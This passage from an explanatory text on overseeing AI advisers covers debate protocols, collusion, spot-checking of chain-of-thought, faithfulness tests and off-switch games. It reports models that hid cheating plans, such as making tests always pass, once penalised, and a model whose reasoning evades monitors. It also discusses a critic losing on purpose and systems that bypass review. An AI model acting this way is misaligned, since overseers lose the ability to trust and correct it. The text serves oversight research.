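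### Debate as a way to direct a check

A second expert can also help the principal make better use of a check she does have. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed doing this with two AI systems that debate an answer in front of a human judge. The basic protocol has four steps.

1. One system, the defender, gives an answer and splits the case for it into smaller claims.
2. The other system, the critic, picks the claim it considers false.
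3. The defender splits that claim in turn, and the two continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check.
4. The judge checks that claim. If it is true, the defender wins, and otherwise the critic wins.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a debate about a large software change. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The defender traces through the function, and the critic disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the company runs and does not need to understand the rest of the code.

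If each claim splits into ten and the debate lasts three rounds, the full argument contains 1,000 basic claims, but the judge checks only one. An expert seeking acceptance in Glazer and Rubinstein's model directs the principal to his strongest point, whereas an opponent in a debate directs the judge to the weakest one, so a single check can be enough to reject a false answer. Irving and his coauthors proved that a judge with limited time can settle very hard problems this way, provided both systems have unlimited computing power.

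### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real systems have limited computing power, and a critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and credit it to Barnes (2020), who saw such arguments arise in experiments.

Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. The defender claims that it is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. Both systems can tell from a standard quick test that the number is not prime. But to pick an interval that contains a factor, the critic would have to factorise the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time, so it can only guess. If one basic claim in a million is false, a critic that guesses will expose it in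 one debate in a million.

An earlier protocol from 2024 avoids the problem by making the defender write out the whole argument in a form a human could judge. This loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead let the critic express uncertainty about where the error is. After the defender splits a claim, the critic gives a probability that each part is true. The defender picks the part whose probability it considers most wrong and states whether that probability is too high or too low. It then splits that part, and the critic gives new probabilities. If these do not fit the critic's earlier estimate, the defender earns a reward proportional to the mismatch, as long as it predicted the direction correctly. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the critic's new probabilities.

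Suppose exactly one of an argument's ten parts is false, and neither system knows which. The critic can give each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part the defender picks is probably true, so the critic's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the defender hides the error the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by about 0.01. The defender gains almost nothing, even though the critic never finds the error.

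A defender with a true answer must still be able to win, which requires its argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose a conclusion holds if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. Someone would have to discredit a quarter of the supporting studies to overturn it, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100.

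If the argument for a true answer is unstable, the critic can defeat the answer by casting slight doubt on many parts of the argument. The protocol therefore rejects some true answers, but a false answer loses whether or not its argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit mathematical claims, which tend to be unstable, to proof-checking software.

These guarantees hold on average over many questions, not for each one. The critic may need far more computing power than the defender, because the bound on its effort includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts. With ten parts, this factor is about a billion. The 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from how an earlier preprint defined stability.

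### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. The defender splits its claim into parts and states which are true. The critic can then either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, in which case the defender loses at once, or draw one part at random for the next round.

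Suppose a conclusion holds if a majority of 99 papers support it, and the defender claims that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 claims are wrong, so checking one at random finds an error at least a quarter of the time. If the defender claims only 50 supporting papers, a single error would overturn the conclusion, and the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The critic can therefore object that the argument is too sensitive.

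With d rounds, each debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, this is 1/64, so 191 debates expose a false answer at least 95% of the time. Checking the whole argument would involve 99³, or almost a million, basic claims.

This guarantee holds for every individual question, and each system does best by following the protocol honestly, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can work with far fewer human judgments if it can only ask the judge questions and use the answers. They conclude that further progress will require either a different assumption about human judgment or a way to use the critic's knowledge of the subject.

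### When both sides have true evidence

These protocols end with a claim that the judge can settle. In many disputes, however, each side can produce some true evidence, and the principal still has to decide who wins. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. She knows that 32 cases support one side and 8 support the other, but not which side has more. Two economists argue for opposite sides, and she has time to verify four cases from each. Both can supply four, so she learns nothing when they do.

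She can find out which economist has more cases to choose from by ranking all possible submissions at random and announcing that the higher-ranked one will win. If each economist submits a single case, the one with 8 cases beats the one with 32 cases 20% of the time. If each submits a set of four, the weaker side wins only 0.2% of the time, because 8 cases make only 70 sets of four, while 32 make 35,960.

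The politician can do even better if each economist knows which cases the other can use. For each economist, she randomly marks about one in 220 of the possible sets, and a marked set beats an unmarked one. For every pair of marked sets, she tosses a coin in advance to decide which wins. The stronger side will have about 160 marked sets to choose from and the weaker side usually none. Even if the weaker side has a few, one of the 160 will almost certainly beat them all. Heckett and Conitzer show that she can then choose the right side at least 99.99% of the time.

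She must commit to the rule before the economists submit anything. The rule also rewards the side with more evidence, which is not always the side with better evidence. In general, even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-hard.

Debaters who can choose among true claims may also use that freedom for purposes unrelated to the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that it is unsafe can win with accurate evidence chosen to point to neglected maintenance. The judge then reaches the right verdict on safety but also forms an untested view about who is to blame.

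They show that this can happen in a protocol where the defender reports a probability at each step. The defender can shift each report by an amount too small for the critic to dispute. These shifts hardly change its chance of winning, but over many rounds they can reveal a lot about the second question. Holland and colleagues propose letting the critic also object when small errors repeatedly go in the same direction. This makes such shifts harder to sustain, but it requires more work from the judge and does not stop a debater from hinting in other ways.

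### What happens when people judge debates

Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), researchers assign the adviser the correct answer in only half the cases. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024, in which judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate.

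Two more recent studies measured people's accuracy before and after a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the researchers also tried to make sure that judges did not already know the answers.

| Study | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
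|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Humans and weaker AI models (2026), human judges | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Humans and weaker AI models (2026), human judges | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The COVID-19 study found the largest difference among judges who began with mainstream beliefs. Their final accuracy was 71.1% after a debate and 55.9% after hearing a single adviser. When the single adviser argued against what these judges first believed, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

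The 2026 result is less secure. The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the judges who saw debates started ten points below those with a single adviser, so part of the rise may be regression to the mean. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a p-value of 1.0 is no real evidence of an effect.

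The design of the comparison also favours debate. The single adviser is right half of the time, so a judge who always believed him would be too, whereas in a debate somebody always argues for the correct answer. A principal whose adviser was honest 90% of the time might do better by following him than by judging a debate with 70% accuracy. *Confirmation bias* describes earlier work with a fairer baseline, in which the judge hears a separate adviser for each answer. This did best among the baselines the researchers tried, which suggests that part of the benefit of debate comes just from hearing both sides.

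*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and coauthors that compares four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. At a given gap in ability, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four games as the stronger system became more capable.

The theorems about debate assume that the judge's verdict on the final claim is correct. If people are consistently wrong about a particular kind of claim, a dishonest debater can win by steering the debate towards such claims.

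### Collusion and shared errors

The guarantees for both cross-verification and debate also assume that the two experts do not collude. Cross-verification catches a consultant who lies while the other tells the truth, but if both tell the same lie, their reports match and the principal acts on the lie. In the example with two regions, both consultants would gain from this after a result of 30%, since each would expect 1.7 if both reported 60%, compared with 1.3 if both told the truth.

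Honest experts can also make the same mistake. Suppose a plant is equally likely to be good or bad, and a survey gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. If both consultants rely on the same survey, their agreed answer is still wrong 20% of the time. If they use two independent surveys, an agreed answer is wrong only 6% of the time, but honest reports now conflict 32% of the time, so a conflict no longer proves that anyone lied. The principal therefore has to choose between a second expert who helps her detect lies and one who helps her detect mistakes.

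Debate protocols discourage collusion by making the game *zero-sum*, so that whatever one system gains, the other loses. This works only if neither system cares about anything else. Suppose the critic gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing, but also places a value of W on the judge accepting its opponent's false answer. If W is greater than 2, the critic does better by losing on purpose. Two copies of the same misaligned model might well share such an aim, and they would probably also share many blind spots.

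Repeating the debate does not solve this problem, for the same reason that extra checks add little when they share a blind spot. Suppose a series of debates exposes 95% of false answers when the critic is independent, but in 10% of cases the two systems share an aim or a blind spot that keeps the critic silent. The principal then catches about 86% of false answers, and further debates cannot raise this above 90%.

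The protocol of Li and colleagues offers some protection because the critic only has to calculate how sensitive the conclusion is and draw a part of the argument at random, without knowing which part is false. If the rule for combining the parts is explicit, the principal could have an ordinary computer program do both, which would leave a colluding critic with no influence. She would still have to judge the last claim correctly and make sure that the parts support the conclusion.

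She can also look for a second expert with the opposite interest. Heckett and Conitzer's economists want opposite policies, so neither gains by letting the other win. The head of the company could consult a firm that would lose business if the plant were built. That firm might exaggerate the risks, but it would have no reason to support the first consultant's lies.

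## Probing the reasoning of an AI system

If the head of the company takes advice from an AI system instead of a consultant, she may be able to see the reasoning it gives for its recommendation. Many current models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Suppose the system recommends the plant and supports this with 50 steps. She has time to examine only a few, and she may not know enough to judge even those.

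### Why seeing the reasoning may not be enough

*Informed oversight*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an overseer who rewards an agent according to how good its output looks to her. The agent may still not serve her aims, even if she is more capable than it is, because it may have worked out things she hasn't.

One example is a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions, where the overseer wants a partly filled grid that can be completed. An agent that has solved the puzzle can give her part of its solution, but she cannot easily tell whether it can be completed. She could solve the puzzle herself, but her solution would probably not match the agent's.

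In this case, the agent can settle the matter by showing the rest of its solution. It cannot do this if she wants a picture with no hidden message. Decoding a message would prove that the picture is bad, but no short proof can show that it is good. Much business advice has the same problem. A system can produce signed orders for the plant's output, but it cannot prove that it has considered every reason the plant might fail.

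Arbital considers letting the overseer see the agent's thoughts, so that she can use everything it knows. This helps only if she understands them. An overseer who knows less than the agent can read all 50 steps of its reasoning and still be unable to tell whether step 31 is sound. Researchers call this difficulty in judging a better-informed agent the *informed oversight problem*.

### Spot-checking the steps

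Assume for now that she can judge any step she examines and that a bad recommendation always rests on at least one false step. If exactly one of the 50 steps is false and she checks five at random, she has a 10% chance of finding the false step. In the earlier plant examples, a pass justified building only if the detection rate was at least 1/3. She reaches that rate with 17 checks, which give her a 34% chance.

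Several false steps are easier to find. If k of the N steps are false and she checks n different ones, she misses them all with probability

(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

| False steps out of 50 | Chance that 5 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a detection rate of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 17 |
| 2 | 19% | 10 |
| 3 | 28% | 7 |
| 5 | 42% | 4 |
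| 10 | 69% | 2 |

A system that is weak at a subject will probably make mistakes in several steps of an argument, so checking a few steps is a fairly good way to expose incompetence. A deceptive system may need only one false step, and it can make that step harder to find by adding true ones. If it adds 150 true steps to a 50-step argument, 17 random checks find the false step only 8.5% of the time. The person checking can limit the number of steps, but each step then has to contain more of the argument and is harder to judge.

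She should also choose the steps at random, as the judge chooses a witness, and only after the system has written out the whole argument. If the system could predict her choice, it would put the false step elsewhere. She has to rely on chance because she has no opponent to direct her to the weakest step, as she would in a debate.

Her own mistakes weaken the check further. If she recognises a false step only half the time, she needs 34 checks instead of 17. If she also wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, 17 checks lead her to reject 16% of sound arguments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites 2020 experiments by Saunders and coauthors in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could identify some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

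Spot checks, however many, can't reveal what an argument leaves out. If all 50 steps behind a recommendation are true but leave out the fact that a competitor is building next door, the recommendation still passes every check.

### Questioning the system until the evidence is strong enough

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* asks how many checks a person needs before she can accept a claim that she could not have established herself. She puts questions to a single model, checks its answers, and rejects the claim at the first failure. The analysis needs three numbers:

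- q, the highest probability that a false claim passes a check she carries out correctly, whatever the model answers
- c, the lowest probability that she carries out a check correctly
- a, the lowest probability that an honest model gives an answer she can use.

In the worst case, a false claim always passes when she makes a mistake. It then passes a single check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). If she accepts only after n passes, the two error bounds are

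probability of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

probability of rejecting a true claim ≤ 1 − (ac)ⁿ.

More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. The reviewer's limit on false acceptances therefore sets the minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejections sets the maximum, though sometimes no number meets both limits.

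The probabilities multiply even if the rounds are not independent, because each bound must hold regardless of what happened in the earlier rounds. This condition is demanding because a bound based on the first check alone would fail if the checks shared a blind spot.

The method works well for checking whether a model has multiplied two tables of numbers correctly. In each check, a person combines the columns at random and compares the result with what the model's answer implies. A wrong answer fails each check at least half of the time, however small the error. If the person and the model each make a mistake in about 1% of checks, a person who runs five checks will accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. The paper compares this with redoing the whole multiplication at once, where a person with a 6% chance of making a mistake may accept a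 wrong answer 6% of the time.

A conference schedule is much harder to check this way. Suppose it must meet 100 requirements and she checks one at random in each round. If she performs 90% of checks correctly, she needs 332 passes to keep the risk of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%. A sound schedule would almost certainly fail at least one of those checks because of her mistakes. She would do better to check all 100 requirements once.

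At least half of the possible checks would reveal an error in the multiplication, whereas only one may reveal an error in the schedule. The 50-step argument is like the schedule, so to find a single false step 95% of the time, she would have to check 48 of the 50 steps, even if she never made a mistake in checking.

She may prefer to follow up on answers that seem suspicious, but the model's answers can influence which ones she picks. The paper therefore counts only the questions she reserves for random checks. If she reserves one in five, the schedule needs 1,663 passes.

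Nobody has measured the human error rates that these results depend on. The paper's simulations replace the person with a second model, which decides what to ask and when to accept an answer. On graduate-level science questions, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 67% of correct initial answers without revision, compared with 15% of wrong ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it 6% to 9% of the time.

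On the harder questions of a test called Humanity's Last Exam, however, Haiku accepted 25% of correct initial answers and 32% of wrong ones. It may not have known enough to ask useful questions, which would be a practical case of the informed oversight problem.

### Auditing a model that is too complex to disclose

A principal who will use a system for thousands of decisions may care more about the general rule it follows than about any one argument. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study a principal who oversees a prediction model with too many parameters for her to understand. She can obtain only a short description of how its predictions vary, on average, with a few variables. She can require this description to match a target, and the agent who builds the model chooses everything else.

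One of their examples is a company that lets a manager build a model for scoring job applicants. Suppose half the applicants have a degree and, independently, 20% have a gap in their employment. The manager wants to add 10 points for a degree and subtract 10 for a gap. The company agrees about degrees but wants to subtract only 7 points for a gap, because a larger penalty would put women at a disadvantage. The company can ask about only one of the two variables.

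Many explanation tools look for the variables that account for most of a model's behaviour. Here that would be the degree, which contributes 25 to the variance of the scores, compared with 16 for gaps. But the company already agrees with how the model treats the degree, so learning about it would leave the average squared error, as the company judges it, at 3² × 0.16 = 1.44. If the company asks about gaps instead, it can set the penalty to 7 and remove the disagreement.

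The company could also ban complex models and allow only a score based on one variable, which it could control completely. It would choose the degree and give up the information about gaps, for a loss of 7² × 0.16 = 7.84, which is worse than even the badly chosen audit. If the company wanted to subtract only 4 points for a gap, the loss would be 5.76 with the badly chosen audit and 2.56 with the ban, so the ban would be better. An audit of gaps would still be better than both.

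Blattner and colleagues prove that, for squared-error losses, the principal does better by allowing complex models and auditing them than by requiring simple ones whenever the audit can capture the disagreement between the two parties more accurately than a simple model can capture what she wants. The best audit uses the variables that best predict where the parties disagree.

A ban on flexible models can create a conflict between a hospital and a software vendor that agree about every patient's risk but care about different groups of patients. A flexible model can give each patient the right risk, so the hospital and vendor have nothing to disagree about. A simple model has to compromise between patients, and the hospital and vendor would then disagree about which patients' errors matter more.

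The test of the theory used about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model predicted repayment from 518 variables, and the regulator could audit five of them. In one application, the regulator wanted to reduce the difference in scores between minority and other applicants. The table shows the difference in approval rates if the lender accepts everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

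| What the regulator does | Approval gap (percentage points) | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the lender free | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Imposes her preferred simple model | 1.0 | 0.114 |
| Allows a complex model and audits average behaviour | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Allows a complex model and audits the source of disagreement | 0.0 | 0.103 |

These results support auditing over banning more clearly than they support one kind of audit over the other. The regulator in the model cares about the difference in average scores, which falls from 10.1 points to 4.6 with the general audit and to 4.0 with the targeted one. In a second application, the regulator cares about prediction errors in a recession. The general audit reduces these from 0.178 to 0.156, and the targeted one reduces them only slightly further.

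The targeted audit also requires the regulator to know where her interests differ from the lender's. A principal who does not know what an AI system might be aiming at cannot choose the right variables. The regulator has another advantage because her description comes from the model's actual predictions, whereas a chain of thought is a description the AI system writes itself.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drives an answer

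Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. To test this, they often ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 reasoning models with published parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, and individual models acknowledged this between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Young also cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and coauthors, which found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

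If these rates carried over to the plant decision, reading the reasoning would only sometimes be a good enough check. Each model's rate also varies a lot with the type of hint. In Young's study, the models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

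A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A principal who reads only the final answer may therefore miss most of the acknowledgments in the reasoning. The measurements are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it does include. They tested three small models and found that the reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, which suggests that the written steps had contributed to the original answer. They also made models unlearn individual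 steps, which changed one model's answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

They also generated many answers to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time, while the other two stayed below 50%. Repetition made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or technical data. Asking the same question again can therefore reveal some omitted reasons, but a principal cannot count on it.

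Their objection matters most if the principal wants to know whether the written steps influenced the advice at all. If she wants to know whether something improper influenced it, an incomplete account can mislead her as much as a false one.

### Reasoning that becomes harder to monitor

Monitoring a model's reasoning can be useful even if the reasoning is not fully faithful, as long as it usually contains signs of bad behaviour. In an OpenAI study described in The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, researchers used one model to read another's reasoning during training. The monitored model's reasoning often included explicit plans to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a test always report success. When the researchers penalised the model for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out but continued to cheat.

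Retraining systems that a monitor catches misbehaving can increase the share that misbehave undetected. Suppose 10% of systems misbehave and a monitor catches 80% of those. The developer retrains every system the monitor catches, which cures half of them and teaches the other half to hide their misbehavior. The share of systems that misbehave falls from 10% to 6%, but the share that misbehave undetected rises from 2% to 6%. The monitor no longer raises any alarms, so the developer may conclude that the problem is solved.

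In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model's reasoning was less monitorable than earlier models'. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability as the extent to which the reasoning contains "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior". According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's model card called the decline "substantial". Astra scored significantly lower than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

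OpenAI also tested how well models could change their reasoning when told to. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. When researchers told Astra that they were monitoring it, it sometimes wrote much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

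OpenAI cautions that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text and reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall. But monitorability also declined in the standard tests, which did not encourage evasion.

Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that Astra cannot yet consistently disguise its methods on more complicated problems, though it is getting better at doing so. A principal may therefore learn more from a model's reasoning when the model has to work through a problem in writing than when it can answer almost at once.

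Later models may be harder to monitor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading such monitoring in some tests. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts objected to a design called a looped Transformer, which OpenAI used in Astra. They feared that other companies would take the idea further and produce models whose reasoning people cannot read at all.

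### Looking inside the model

Another option is to examine the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. A *probe* is usually a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the answer is correct. Young cites research on whether activations contain information about correctness that the written reasoning leaves out, and suggests such methods may reveal gaps that reading the text would miss.

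Zaman and Srivastava use a related method, the *logit lens*, which translates activations from the middle of the computation into words. They use it to trace ideas connected with a hint through the model, even when those ideas never appear in the written reasoning.

The advantage of such methods is that they do not depend on what the system writes. But to estimate a probe's detection rate, researchers need examples known to be good or bad, and the rate may be different for a kind of deception they have never seen. Neither of these studies measures how often a probe would catch a system that deliberately distorts its advice. Financial Express reports that OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to relying only on written reasoning.

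### What this means for the economic models

The models in the earlier sections usually assume that the principal knows her check's detection rate. Suppose instead that a monitor catches either 90% or 10% of bad plants, and she considers the two equally likely. For a single decision, she can treat the detection rate as 50%. In the plant example with a gain of 4 million and a loss of 6 million, she earns 0.5 million on average if she builds whenever the monitor passes the plant. This is the average of a 1.7 million gain if the monitor is good and a 0.7 million loss if it is poor. If she thinks the chance of a poor monitor is above 71%, she should not build even after a pass.

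Repeating the check also helps less than it would if the monitor were known to catch 50% of bad plants. Three checks miss 36.5% of bad plants instead of 12.5%, because the monitor is either good in all three or poor in all three.

The models also treat the detection rate as a property of the check. The expert may lie more or less often in response to it, but he does not usually change it. Training can change the rate, as the OpenAI study found, so a rate measured on one version of a system may be wrong for the next. A fall in the number of alarms may mean that the system behaves better or that the monitor catches less. To tell which, the developer has to keep testing the monitor on known cases of misbehavior by the system.

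The principal learned something about the plant by telephoning the grid operator, but by checking written reasoning she may learn only that the system can produce a sound argument for its recommendation. If the argument is complete and she can verify all of it, this doesn't matter, because the plant will be profitable whatever the system's motives were. If she checks only part of it, she has to rely on the parts she did not see, so it matters whether the system would have recommended the plant without the reasons it gave.

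Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every important choice by an AI agent should come with a condition under which the agent would have chosen differently, stated so that a third party can test it. If the system says it recommends a plant because the grid has spare capacity, the person it advises can ask again with figures that show an overloaded grid. If it still recommends the plant, spare capacity was probably not the deciding reason. If it changes its recommendation, the stated reason has at least passed a test, though a system that recognises such tests could give the expected answer.

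## When the AI system decides whether to submit to review

In the models so far, the principal decides whether to check. An AI system that can place orders and sign contracts may be able to act before she checks anything. Suppose the head of the company lets such a system run her building programme, and it finds a site next to a nature reserve. It could sign the construction contract at once, or send her the plan and wait.

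### Why a system would choose to wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice. The system can act at once, bypassing human review by disabling its off switch or by other means. It can shut itself down, or it can announce its plan and wait for a human to let it proceed or switch it off. Its only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

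Suppose the plant is worth 4 million to the principal if she does not mind building next to the reserve, and costs her 6 million if she does. She knows whether she minds. The system assigns an 80% probability that she does not.

| What the system does | Value if she does not mind (millions) | Value if she minds (millions) | Average (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the contract | 4 | −6 | 2.0 |
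| Drops the project | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for her decision | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |

Waiting is better than signing by 1.2 million, the average loss from the plants she would stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly in her own interest, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the system thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. In effect, the system learns about what she wants from her decision without giving anything up.

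This holds only if her decision is related to what the plant is worth to her. If she approved half of all plans at random, waiting would earn 1 million on average and signing would earn 2 million. In general, a system prefers waiting to acting if it expects the actions she would stop to be worse, on balance, than not acting.

A principal who makes mistakes will also stop some good plans. If she decides wrongly with probability ε, waiting earns 3.2 − 4.4ε, so the system waits only if she is wrong less than 27% of the time. If it were 95% sure that she did not mind, it would wait only if she was wrong less than 7% of the time. If it were certain, it would sign given any chance of a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is fallible, a system leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Sometimes a system should not wait, as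 in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

They also derive a formula for a system whose belief about the action's value is normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its gain from waiting is

σ² × S − |μ| × C,

where S is the average rate at which her probability of approving rises with the value of the action, and C is the probability that she overturns the system's best guess. The second term is what the system would lose if she overturned its guess at random. For a principal who makes no mistakes and an action worth 1 million on average, the gain is 0.08 million if the standard deviation is 1 million and 0.40 million if it is 2 million.

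A designer might therefore want to make the system very unsure of itself, but that can lead it to wait when signing would earn more. Suppose the principal is wrong 30% of the time. If the system correctly estimates an 80% chance that she does not mind, it signs and earns 2 million on average. If it is built to estimate 50% instead, it waits and earns only 1.88 million on average. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, encouraging a system to wait reduced its value more sharply when it had more actions to choose from.

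They add that the argument assumes the human's decision is the system's only source of information about what she wants. If she is wrong 10% of the time, waiting earns 2.76 million. A system that could learn her wishes from her old emails would earn 3.2 million by avoiding review, reading the emails and then deciding.

However, learning her wishes from what she does may not be easy. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that nobody can work out from a person's behaviour both what she wants and how rational she is without further assumptions. When she stops a plan, the system cannot be sure whether she dislikes it or has made a mistake. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a system may not be certain to learn our actual preferences by deferring, and may not value learning.

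### When the principal sees only part of the situation

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. The human and the system still share a goal, but each may see things the other doesn't.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant writes code that works on just one version, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations of operating system version and code version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

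| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. If her computer runs version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If it runs version 2.0, the code is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. Their average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1.

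The assistant can do better by running the old code without asking and asking only about the new code. Asking about the old code only does harm, because she would stop it in the one case where it works, fearing a crash that only the new code could cause, and asking about the new code is enough to prevent that crash. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75, compared with 0.5 if the assistant never asked.

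In this example, the user makes no mistakes given what she knows, and the assistant wants exactly what she wants. The assistant still has a reason to avoid review, much like the expert in an earlier section who expects the principal to reject a good project. The result doesn't depend on the user drawing subtle conclusions from being asked, since she would make the same decisions if she ignored what the assistant's request revealed.

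Garber and colleagues prove that the system has an optimal strategy of always waiting if it knows nothing relevant that the human does not, and one of never waiting if the human knows nothing relevant that the system does not. Full communication has similar effects. If the assistant can tell the human which code it has written, it can always ask, and the average payoff rises to 2. The average would also be 2 if she told the assistant her version and let it decide.

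Between these extremes, better information can make the system ask less. In a variant of the example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. The user agrees when the version is 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. Her refusals stop type A code in two cases, where the code is worth 1 and −2, so they help on balance.

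If the user could see the full version number, she would approve code of unknown type on version 1.1, since it is worth 0.5 on average. She would still refuse on version 1.0, because the code might be type B. She would therefore block type A code only on version 1.0, where running it is worth 1, so the assistant should run type A code without asking. It should still ask about type B code. The average payoff rises to 1.33. The user is better informed and better off, but the assistant consults her half as often and runs type A code on version 1.1, which she would have stopped before.

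Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which the system asks less often after it becomes less informed, after it gains more ways to describe what it has seen, or after the human loses some of her ways to describe what she has seen. More information or communication never lowers the best average payoff the two can achieve, if each takes the other's strategy into account. But it changes which combinations of actions they can carry out, and the best combination may involve more or less asking.

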